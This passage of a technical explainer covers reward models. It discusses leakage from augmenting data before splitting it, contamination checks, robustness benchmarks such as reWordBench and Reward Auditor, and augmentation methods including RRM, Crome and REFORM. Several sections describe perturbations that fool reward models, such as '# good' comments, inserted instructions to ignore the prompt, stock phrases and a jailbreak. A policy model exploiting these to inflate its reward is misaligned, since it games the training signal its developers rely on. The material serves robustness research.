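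The same researchers suspected this error in eleven published studies that predicted premature birth from recordings of the uterus. The studies used a public dataset of 300 recordings, only 38 of them from premature births. The seven that reported an AUC gave values between 0.89 and 0.99. Vandewiele and colleagues could come close to the published results only by creating the extra examples before splitting the data. When they split the data first, the eleven methods had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62. The data were numerical measurements, but the same leak can occur with text whenever copies resemble their originals.

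Preventing the leak means assigning every source item and its copies to one group and splitting by group. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends this for all records derived from one source. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of computer hardware, also puts near-identical originals in the same group. It measures leakage as

L = test images with a group member in training / all test images.

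L was 0 for the split by group and 0.75 for a random split of the same images.

Preference data needs broader groups than this, because pairs can be related without being reworded copies. Four ranked responses to one prompt make six pairs, and training on five of them gives a reward model a good deal of information about the sixth, so all six should go on the same side of the split. Generated pairs should also go on the same side as the examples used to generate them. If a developer shows a language model all fifty pairs and asks for more like them, none of the fifty can be used as clean holdout data for a reward model trained on the results.

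The test set should also include unaltered items, even after a correct split. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, advises against augmenting test data at all, because a model may overfit the characteristics of the augmented examples, and a test set with the same characteristics will not reveal the overfitting. For example, a reward model trained on one program's paraphrases could learn to rely on that program's style. If the developer also tests on altered copies, they should include some kinds of perturbation that the training data lacked.

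### Why string matching misses reworded copies

According to Lambert, developers usually look for test items in training data by searching for shared runs of several words, called n-grams, or shared strings of about 50 characters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* removed every preference pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt.

These searches find real leaks. A search for shared runs of eight words found overlap between UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the benchmark TruthfulQA. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Skywork-Reward* that about 5,000 prompts in their preference data might overlap with the reward model benchmark RewardBench.

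A check for shared 13-word runs can easily miss a reworded copy. For example, the prompt "Explain in two sentences why the sky looks blue during the day but red at sunset" has 16 words, so it contains four such runs. Replacing "looks" with "appears" changes all four. A fuller paraphrase, "In a couple of sentences, tell me what makes the daytime sky blue and the evening sky red", doesn't share even two consecutive words with the original.

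Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filters that AI companies have published to the semantic duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.3% of the duplicates of MBPP. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Many of these duplicates shared only an algorithm with the test item, so filters may do better on plain paraphrases. But paraphrases alone can greatly inflate benchmark scores. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded test items matched the much stronger GPT-4 on three popular benchmarks.

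A filter that removes very little therefore does not prove that the data is clean. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed 27 that either matched a benchmark item exactly or shared both a run of words and a title, name or source with one. That rule suits its stated purpose of catching copies of particular items without discarding every prompt of the same general type, but it would miss a thorough paraphrase.

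Comparing embeddings catches more duplicates, but the developer has to choose a threshold. *RouteLLM* (2024) discarded test items whose similarity to a training example was at least 0.95. With a different embedding model, Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs they sampled above 0.8 were duplicates, and that the share rose most steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. A high threshold therefore misses many duplicates, but lowering it discards many unrelated examples. The researchers used similarity only to find candidate pairs, then had a language model judge each one. In a check against human labels, the model marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates, but missed 30% of the cases where a CodeForces problem was a special case of a training problem.

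The developer can skip this search for copies they made themselves, as long as each copy carries its source item's identifier. They still need to search public preference data, because someone else may have reworded the same prompt years earlier and kept no record of it.

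## Measuring and training reward models' invariance to rewording

Reworded copies add little to an estimate of a reward model's accuracy, but they are useful for measuring how much its rankings depend on wording. If a rewording preserves the label but the ranking flips, the model must have ranked one of the two versions incorrectly. Developers can also train on the copies to try to teach the reward model to give the same score to responses with the same meaning.

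### How much rankings change

Wu and colleagues applied the 28 transformations in their benchmark, reWordBench, to pairs from RewardBench. They tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a score, and the other three are language models that read both responses and pick one. The table shows how many percentage points ranking accuracy fell for the least and most affected models (negative numbers are gains).

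| Change | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 2 |
| Invented Twitter handle at the end | −9 | 2 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | −1 | 23 |
| Better response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 | 43 |
| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter thirteen places | 5 | 64 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | −22 | 20 |
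| "# bad" after each line of the better program, "# good" after each line of the worse | 35 | 86 |

The format swap lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from above 95% to 73%, although it left the mathematics unchanged. Ordinary paraphrasing lowered the same model's accuracy by 16 points. Large models were about as brittle as small ones. The gains in accuracy also indicate instability, since a random Twitter handle should not make a reward model better at choosing between responses.

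Of the seven scoring models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. The model a developer picks may therefore depend on how the test pairs are worded.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose rewording 50 pairs breaks six correct rankings and repairs five wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 11 of the 50 rankings have changed. Scores can also change when rankings don't. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed scores a lot but hardly affected accuracy, and they warn that these score changes could make reinforcement learning unstable.

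### Measuring a drop with few source items

A small holdout set can measure such a drop more precisely than it can measure accuracy itself. Take K source items with m wordings each, and compare accuracy on the originals with average accuracy on the other m − 1 wordings. If all wordings have the same variance σ² and the same intra-cluster correlation ρ, then

Var(drop) = (σ²/K) × (1 − ρ) × m/(m − 1).

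For fifty pairs at 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.8, the difference in accuracy between the originals and their rewordings has a standard error of 3.6 points with one rewording of each pair and 2.7 with nine. If the originals were compared with single rewordings of fifty different pairs, it would be 8.0. The high correlation that made nine rewordings of each pair only as useful as about eleven new pairs helps here, because a pair that is hard in both wordings lowers both accuracies, and this effect cancels out in the difference.

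Zang and colleagues built their testing framework, Reward Auditor, on this kind of comparison. They replace right-or-wrong results with the reward model's confidence, meaning the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the better response. For each pair i, they subtract the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it. If the mean of these N differences is D and their standard deviation is S, then

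effect size d = D/S, and test statistic t = d√N.

They use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result. They assume that if the perturbation has no systematic effect, a fall of a given size is as likely as an equal rise. They give each difference a random sign, recalculate t and repeat this B times. If c of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original t, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

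Confidence contains more information than rankings alone. Suppose a rewording of fifty pairs breaks six rankings and repairs one, a drop of 10 points. Seven coin tosses would give at least six heads 6% of the time, so the drop might be chance. But the model's confidence on the other 43 pairs may also have changed. If the mean fall in confidence over all fifty is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.15, then d is 0.4, t is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. If each pair has several rewordings, the program should give them all the same random sign, since they are not independent.

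With enough pairs, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Zang and colleagues therefore reject a reward model only if the p-value is low and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses. They also correct for testing many perturbations, because ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time when nothing is wrong. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It sorts the L p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no more than 5% × k/L, and reports the effects with the k smallest p-values. Reward Auditor loosens this threshold for groups of perturbations in which real effects appear more common.

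Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models with ten perturbations. On chat, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Adding spaces around punctuation in the prompt affected only three. Four models had no significant drop in confidence under any of the ten perturbations. Confidence was much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

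The effect sizes are an imperfect basis for comparing models because confidence depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but moves the confidences towards 0 or 1.

To test whether the audit predicts anything about policies, the researchers chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They used each model to train one policy on clean data and another on perturbed prompts and responses, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its perturbed policy tended to do against its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. That correlation comes from only ten models, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to inflate it. The comparison measures how much perturbed training harms a policy, so it doesn't establish which reward model produces the best policy.

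### Memorisation or harder inputs

A drop in accuracy after rewording can have several causes besides memorisation, including perturbations that make some labels wrong. One reWordBench transformation replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, so the text looks the same to a person but contains different characters. Accuracy fell by 20 points or more for at least eight of the ten models.

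 The likeliest reason is that the models had rarely met such text, which has nothing to do with memorising preference pairs.

Comparing models helps to separate the causes. The format swap cost the Skywork model 23 points, but another model, InternLM2-20B, went from 94% to 95%. The swap therefore didn't make the mathematics harder to judge in general, and the Skywork model had probably learned to rely on the format. Its scores support this, because the swap tended to lower the scores of correct solutions and raise those of incorrect ones. (InternLM2-20B had weaknesses of its own. One jailbreak prompt took its accuracy on safety pairs from 87% to 32%.)

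Relying on a format is different from remembering particular pairs. To detect memorisation, a developer can reword both the training pairs and unseen pairs from the same source. Suppose accuracy falls from 97% to 84% on the training pairs and from 80% to 74% on the unseen ones. Some of the 7-point difference between these falls would arise even without memorisation, because random errors reduce a higher accuracy by more. If rewording made a fifth of all rankings random, accuracy would fall by 6 points on the unseen pairs and 9.4 points on the training pairs. Only the remaining 3.6 points of the fall on the training pairs would suggest that the model had memorised their wording.

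A model with accuracy far below 50%, such as 10%, must be responding systematically to something, because random confusion pulls accuracy towards 50%. With the contradictory code comments, the model is presumably responding to the words "good" and "bad".

### Why implicit reward models depend on particular words

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which they marked as better, and four that disagree. Both types of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. The implicit models had learned to prefer the original wording of the agreeing responses, and they ranked disagreement above agreement in almost every paraphrased pair.

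The explanation lies in how one training step changes the score of some other response. In an explicit model whose hidden representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

h · (h_better − h_worse),

where h is the other response's representation, and h_better and h_worse are those of the training pair. A paraphrase of the better response usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too.

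In an implicit reward model, making "Yes" more likely at the start of a response makes other words less likely there. "Certainly" may be among the words that lose the most probability because it can be used in the same place, so a paraphrase that begins with it can score lower. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model's accuracy on words absent from training stays at 50%, however long it trains.

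They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models recognised these routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit ones, but could not produce a single correct route.

The results on ordinary preference data are less one-sided. The figures below are average ranking accuracies over six language models, in percent.

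| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat**, unseen pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| **Mathematics**, unseen pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, the implicit models were less accurate than the explicit models on reworded responses, but their accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. They had less accuracy to lose because they started much lower. After training on mathematics, the implicit models lost 46 points on a second mathematics set, while the explicit models lost nothing. Every correct answer in that set has a box around it, so the format may partly explain the explicit models' 98.8%.

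If the diagnosis is right, implicit models should gain more from training on reworded responses, because the copies spread the preference over more words. Razin and colleagues trained only on the original wordings, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Searching for the wording that fails

An average drop describes the effect of typical rewordings, whereas *Preference Instability in Reward Models* measures worst-case rates by repeatedly rewriting a pair to try to flip a correct ranking. This search flipped between 28% and 64% of the pairs that four reward models had ranked correctly. The highest rates come from a set of questions about common misconceptions, but three of the four models had ranked fewer than 30% of those pairs correctly before any rewriting, so the pairs available to flip were an unusual minority.

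The paper also tries to repair the failures without retraining the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For one Skywork model, a classifier barely distinguished flipped paraphrases from original pairs using the raw representations (51% accuracy), but reached 95% using the sparse features. A small add-on then learned to adjust the model's scores based on these features.

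On pairs about harmlessness, the add-on repaired 20.5% of that model's flipped paraphrases and broke 6.2% of the rankings that had been correct on the original wording. On these figures alone, it repairs more rankings than it breaks only if more than about 23% of the pairs arrive in a wording that causes a flip. It may do less damage elsewhere, since the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 87%. The add-on repaired 81.3% of the flips caused by appended warnings and praise, which are stock phrases and so easier to detect and discount than scattered word changes.

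### Two ways to train on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem in training. Their data, HelpSteer2, consists of individual responses with human ratings, so the reward model learns to predict a rating instead of a preference. A language model, Llama 3 70B, paraphrased each response. Let s be the human rating, r the model's score for the original response and r̃ its score for the paraphrase. They compared three losses, averaged over the data:

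- standard: (r − s)²
- augmented: (r − s)² + (r̃ − s)²
- regularised: (r − s)² + α(r − r̃)², with α = 10.

The augmented loss treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating as the original. The regularised loss penalises any gap between the scores for the original and the paraphrase, and never compares the paraphrase with the rating.

The two are more alike than they look. If r̄ is the average of the two scores, the augmented loss equals

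2(r̄ − s)² + ½(r − r̃)².

Adding paraphrases as data therefore penalises the gap, but only weakly. The augmented loss gives the gap a quarter of the weight it gives the error in the average score, whereas the regularised loss gives the gap ten times the weight it gives the error in the original score. Suppose the rating is 3 and the model scores the original 3.0 and the paraphrase 2.6. Moving both scores to 2.8 reduces the augmented loss from 0.16 to 0.08, and the regularised loss from 1.6 to 0.04.

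A model that gives every response the same score incurs no consistency penalty, so a strong penalty can lead it to give similar scores to responses that differ in quality. The rating term counteracts this, and the balance depends on α.

### Whether the penalty halved the damage

The three reward models gave the following results on RewardBench and its transformed version. Accuracies are in percent and falls in percentage points.

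| Category and training | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Fall, paraphrases | Fall, other changes | Fall, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat**, standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Augmented | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Regularised | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| **Chat Hard**, standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Augmented | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
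| Regularised | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| **Safety**, standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Augmented | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Regularised | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| **Reasoning**, standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Augmented | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Regularised | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

Wu and colleagues highlight Chat Hard, a set of conversations with subtle differences, where regularisation cut the fall in accuracy on transformed pairs roughly in half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. A smaller fall does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a model that guessed at random would have no fall. Here accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the transformed pairs and dropped by 4.2 on the original pairs, so more than half of the improvement came from this drop.

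On Safety, the regularised model's accuracy was 5.7 points lower on the original pairs and 2.2 points lower on the transformed ones, so it lost less accuracy under transformation but was worse on both sets. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. However, it has no explicit code or arithmetic either, and accuracy on the transformed Reasoning pairs rose by 3.2 points.

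They argue that transformed accuracy is a better measure of quality, because a model can do well on the original pairs by overfitting. This is a fair point about the leaderboard models, whose developers could tune them to RewardBench. It is less convincing for three models trained on the same separate dataset, where a lower score on the original pairs looks like a real loss of quality.

The better choice of model then depends on how often users' text resembles the transformed pairs. On Chat Hard, the regularised model does better if more than about 54% of cases resemble them. The threshold is 42% on Chat and 35% on Reasoning, while on Safety the standard model always does better. The transformed set includes encoded prompts and misleading code comments, which few users produce, so the balance in real use could differ considerably from these figures.

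The most encouraging result, in the column for other changes, is that models trained only on paraphrases became more robust to typos, quotation marks, jailbreaks and other changes absent from training. This is the third of the five levels of test, which uses unseen kinds of perturbation. Simply adding paraphrases to the training data achieved between two-fifths and about half of the regularised model's improvement in that column.

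Robustness to paraphrasing itself improved less reliably. On Chat Hard, the fall barely moved, from 6.6 points to 6.4, even though the same language model paraphrased the training and test responses. One possible reason is that small differences in wording decide some of these close pairs, so that a paraphrase really does change which response is better. No amount of training could remove that part of the fall. (The Reasoning figures for paraphrases are hard to interpret, since the benchmark's description excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing.)

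Neither method raised accuracy on the original pairs in any category. These pairs come from a different source than the training data, so in this experiment paraphrases did not help a reward model judge new, unaltered cases.

Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but in preliminary trials this did worse than paraphrasing the responses. They give no figures or explanation. A likely reason is that both responses share the prompt, so rewording it often shifts both scores together without changing their ranking.

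### From the reward model to the policy

The regularised reward model did better than the standard one when Wu and colleagues used it to choose responses. They tested best-of-n selection, with 64 responses to each prompt, and also fine-tuned the language model on responses chosen this way. Llama 3 70B, used as the judge, rated the regularised model's results better in up to 59% of cases.

A reward model trained with a penalty on score differences between paraphrases can choose better responses despite lower accuracy on clean pairs. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses favours those whose scores are too high by accident, and some of these errors come from wording. The penalty should reduce those errors, even if it also hides some real differences in quality.

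The evidence for a better policy is suggestive but has gaps. Judge models tend to favour longer responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison on responses whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (words or word fragments). The regularised model won 58% and 57% of the best-of-64 comparisons and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons. At 250, the standard error is about 3 points, so 52% can't be distinguished from a tie.

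The judge was also the model that had paraphrased the training data, and no people checked its verdicts, so the comparison offers only some support for a consistency penalty. It offers no support for the simpler practice of adding reworded copies to the training set, because it did not include the augmented reward model.

### More copies and consistent mistakes

Earlier work on small text classifiers suggests that extra paraphrases soon stop helping. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2024) trained models such as BERT on 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven datasets, with twenty runs per setting. On a test of grammatical acceptability, adding one paraphrase of each example raised BERT's score from 75.1 to 75.6, but adding two lowered it to 74.6. Across the study, using more than two paraphrases significantly reduced performance. Paraphrasing is especially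 ill-suited to the grammar task because it may correct the error that determines the label.

A consistency penalty doesn't always help either. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) applied one to a classifier of user requests, using three copies of each example altered by swapping, deleting or repeating words. On one dataset, accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within the noise. On a harder dataset, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The paper's explanation is that ordinary training already pulled examples of the same class together, while the altered copies may have added noise. Reward models lack such classes, so an explicit penalty may help them more.

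Consistency under rewording is useful only if the reward model judges responses by the right criteria. A model that always prefers the longer response will rank a pair the same way after any rewording that doesn't change which response is longer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rephrasing barely affected two reward models for step-by-step reasoning, but this did not make them robust to logical errors.

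The same problem arises when consistency replaces human labels in training. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a model for consistent answers and critiques, and got the best results in its comparison without human-annotated training data. Rewarding consistency can make a mostly correct model more reliable, but it can't by itself reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

A reward model also has to change its ranking when the meaning changes. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a reward model consistent if it adjusts its scores appropriately when the meaning of the prompt changes. They improved consistency partly through data augmentation, and chatbots trained with the more consistent reward models gave more useful responses. Paraphrases alone can't teach this ability, because the correct ranking stays the same when a pair is paraphrased.

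## Training pairs that change the content of a response or swap its prompt

Developers can make new training pairs by editing the content of a response or moving it to another prompt. Unlike paraphrases, these pairs can teach a reward model to lower its score when a fact is wrong or when a good answer appears under a question it doesn't address. They need new labels, which usually come from a rule rather than a person.

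Such pairs can also correct habits that paraphrasing leaves alone, such as favouring longer responses.

### A cue that always accompanies quality

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses response length to illustrate the problem. If the longer response wins in 80% of training pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. In the researchers' own data, the longer response won in about 60% of pairs.

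If length always accompanies quality, the data can't show which of the two people care about. Let q be one response's lead in quality over the other and a its lead in length, in hundreds of words. A reward model could use both:

P(response 1 is preferred) = σ(b·q + c·a).

Suppose every extra point of quality comes with 100 extra words, so that a equals q in every pair. A model with b = 1 and c = 0 scores responses on quality alone, and one with b = 0 and c = 1 scores them on length alone. Both give the same probability for every training pair, so more pairs of this kind can't distinguish them. But if a policy pads a response with 300 useless words, the first model's score doesn't change, while the second gives the padded version a 95% probability of being preferred.

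Real cues are less reliable, but a small dataset has few examples that contradict them. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, it loses in only ten of fifty pairs. A developer could balance the lengths by hand, but the same problem arises with bold text, emojis, stock phrases and cues that nobody has noticed.

### Moving responses to other prompts

Length and formatting belong to a response whatever the prompt, whereas its quality depends on the prompt. RRM, short for robust reward model, uses this difference to make new training pairs in four steps:

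1. Shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each example two random partners. The three examples have six responses between them.
2. Keep the first example's prompt and pair the six responses in every possible way. This gives 15 pairs, of which 14 are new.
3. In the eight new pairs that contain one on-topic response, label that response the winner.
4. In the six pairs that contain only off-topic responses, label the result a tie.

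If the prompt asks how to boil an egg and the partners' prompts are about taxes and Roman history, even the worse egg answer ranks above the better tax answer, and the tax answer ties with the Roman history answer.

In the pairs with a winner, every response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts, so the response alone does not predict whether it will win. The ties directly penalise scoring one off-topic response above another because of its length or layout.

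Most of these pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues had 700,000 preference pairs, from which they could generate 9.8 million new ones. They took a random half of the new pairs and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, with ties labelled 0.5. They kept about a third, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs, including the originals. In this final set, the winning responses were shorter on average than the losing ones, perhaps because the off-topic responses that the ordinary model had scored too highly tended to be long.

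The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. Both reward models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter language model. Each takes two responses together as input and picks one.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| With RRM pairs | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |

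RewardBench comes from a different source than the training data, so it is the fourth of the five levels of test. The improvement was uneven, with Chat Hard rising by 14 points and Reasoning falling by 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that cues such as length matter less in mathematics and code, and that an automatic check of the answer may be a better reward there. Swapped prompts also don't train the reward model to find a wrong step in an on-topic solution.

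The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy by direct preference optimisation. On AlpacaEval-2, a test in which a judge model compares responses, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.46% to 52.49% after a statistical adjustment for length. Without the adjustment, it rose from 41.07% to 43.31%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The new policy therefore won about as often with much shorter responses, which is a real improvement if the old policy was padding its answers, though a smaller one than the 19-point gain suggests.

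Much of the gain may also come from correcting length alone. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, reached an adjusted win rate of 48.29% and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, another chat test (8.39 against 8.31). The ties contributed little. Without them, RRM's adjusted win rate was 51.73% and its MT-Bench score was 8.44.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the winning responses in the training data, then trained both kinds of reward model. When they later added the phrase to some candidate responses at random, best-of-n selection favoured those candidates more with the ordinary model than with RRM. This is cleaner evidence than the benchmark gains because the phrase had no connection with quality.

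As with reworded copies, a developer who uses RRM should split the data before augmenting it. Otherwise, responses from the holdout set can appear in training pairs as the off-topic response.

### When the on-topic response is harmful

RRM labels an on-topic response the winner even if it lost its original comparison. Liu and colleagues assume the losing response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. The assumption is reasonable for everyday chat but fails for safety data.

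Suppose a prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's flat. The better response refuses, and the worse one gives working instructions. A third response, taken from another example, is a recipe for lentil soup. Under RRM's rule, the burglary instructions rank above the recipe. A person judging safety would choose the recipe because it is harmless, even though it is useless here.

The rule does even worse with a refusal from another safety example. "I can't help with that" may have answered a question about explosives, but it also suits the question about burglary. RRM treats it as off-topic and trains the reward model to score it below the instructions.

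Each example's original loser wins four of the 14 new pairs, so one harmful response can produce up to four wrong labels. Such labels were probably rare in the RRM experiment, because PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset in its mixture, supplied only about 27,000 of the 700,000 pairs. The gain of 5.4 points on Safety therefore doesn't prove that the rule works for a dataset of mostly harmful requests. For such data, a developer could leave out the new pairs in which a harmful response wins, and count a refusal as on-topic under any harmful prompt.

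### Editing one quality at a time

Every pair that RRM adds contains at least one off-topic response. Such pairs can't teach a reward model to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit the responses instead. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a prompt with its two responses and names five attributes that determine quality.
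2. It rewrites the losing response to improve one attribute at a time. Each improved version beats the response it came from.
3. It rewrites the winning response to worsen one attribute at a time. Each worsened version loses to the original.
4. A program places pairs of responses, both original and edited, under unrelated prompts and labels them ties.
5. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, using the same 0.2 threshold as RRM.

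In the paper's example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. To make the response less accurate, Gemini replaced the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter. The edited response is just as fluent and keeps the table, so the reward model has to detect the false explanation.

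Other edits are less precise. To worsen clarity, Gemini removed the sentences that explain how each cause warms the planet, which also made the response shorter and less complete. The label is still right, but a reward model could learn from this pair that longer responses are better. The ties are meant to prevent that. Under an unrelated question, both versions are useless, so the longer one should gain nothing. For a score difference d, the loss on a tie is

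−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the error from learning on such edits depends only weakly on the number of irrelevant cues, ℓ. Ignoring constants, ℓ enters the bound through the logarithm in √(log(k + ℓ) / m), where k is the number of quality attributes and m is the number of edited pairs. The proof assumes that an edit leaves every irrelevant cue unchanged. The clarity edit violates this assumption, so the theorem explains why edits that satisfy it would work but doesn't guarantee the result for the edits Gemini actually made.

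### Crome's results

Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They generated roughly eleven times as many new ones, and filtering left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers reconstructed reWordBench because it wasn't public.

| Test | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
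|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unseen pairs | 74.55 | 75.20 | 74.02 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Chat Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| reWordBench | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |

Crome beat RRM by 12.4 points on Safety and 7.1 on Reasoning, but by only 1.3 on Chat Hard. The Safety gain is the most dependable, ranging from 6.5 to 12.4 points in six comparisons across three language models and two types of reward model. On Chat Hard, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

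Crome had the lowest accuracy of the three on unseen pairs from UltraFeedback, but on RewardBench it gained more than 6 points over the original data. A developer who compared the methods only on a random holdout from the training source would have had no reason to choose it.

Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration in the reconstructed reWordBench, although it had not trained on those alterations. Its average lead on the benchmark was 8 points. It also led by 5.3 points on the unaltered pairs, so roughly two-thirds of the 8-point lead comes from higher accuracy in general and the rest from greater robustness to the alterations.

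Some of the gain depends on the model that writes the edits. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the stronger model's knowledge. That is plausible, but given the size of the drops, that knowledge also seems to matter a great deal.

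The researchers also compared several kinds of tie. Training on the quality edits without ties gave the worst results of the Crome variants. Ties under unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the two a tie. Ties between a response and its paraphrase also helped.

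Crome also did better than RRM in best-of-n selection. With 32 responses to each prompt, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases, RRM's better in 22%, and the rest as ties. The safety results are less encouraging, and the table shows the percentage of harmful prompts for which the selected response was also harmful.

| Responses to choose from | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
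| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Crome reduced the rate of harmful responses, with little change in refusals of harmless prompts. But choosing from more responses raised that rate with all three reward models. Crome cut the increase from 9.4 points to 7.2, so most of the weakness behind it remained.

### Searching for the reward model's own failures

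RRM and Crome generate pairs for the whole dataset and then discard the easy ones. In adversarial training, developers instead search for inputs that a model gets wrong, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and train the model again.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with a method called REFORM. To find a good response that the reward model underrates, REFORM builds one word by word. At each step, it takes the most likely next words from a language model trained on the human preferences and chooses one that gives the unfinished response a low reward, with some allowance for fluency. To find a bad response that the reward model overrates, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for high rewards. It keeps an altered response only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other response in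 the original pair.

The labels are correct only if the first language model still writes good responses while the program steers it towards low rewards. If the steering produces a bad response, its low reward was correct, and the new pair will teach the reward model a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to assess whether altered responses still belonged to the right class, and suggest another round of human labelling to improve the data.

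The REFORM paper tests its method on two safety datasets, with 42,537 and about 74,000 training pairs. It reports adding 5% more data, but its table of dataset sizes implies 10%. Both figures could be correct if the program chose 5% of the pairs and made one good and one bad variant of each. Even 10% is far less than RRM added when it expanded the same datasets to eight times their original size.

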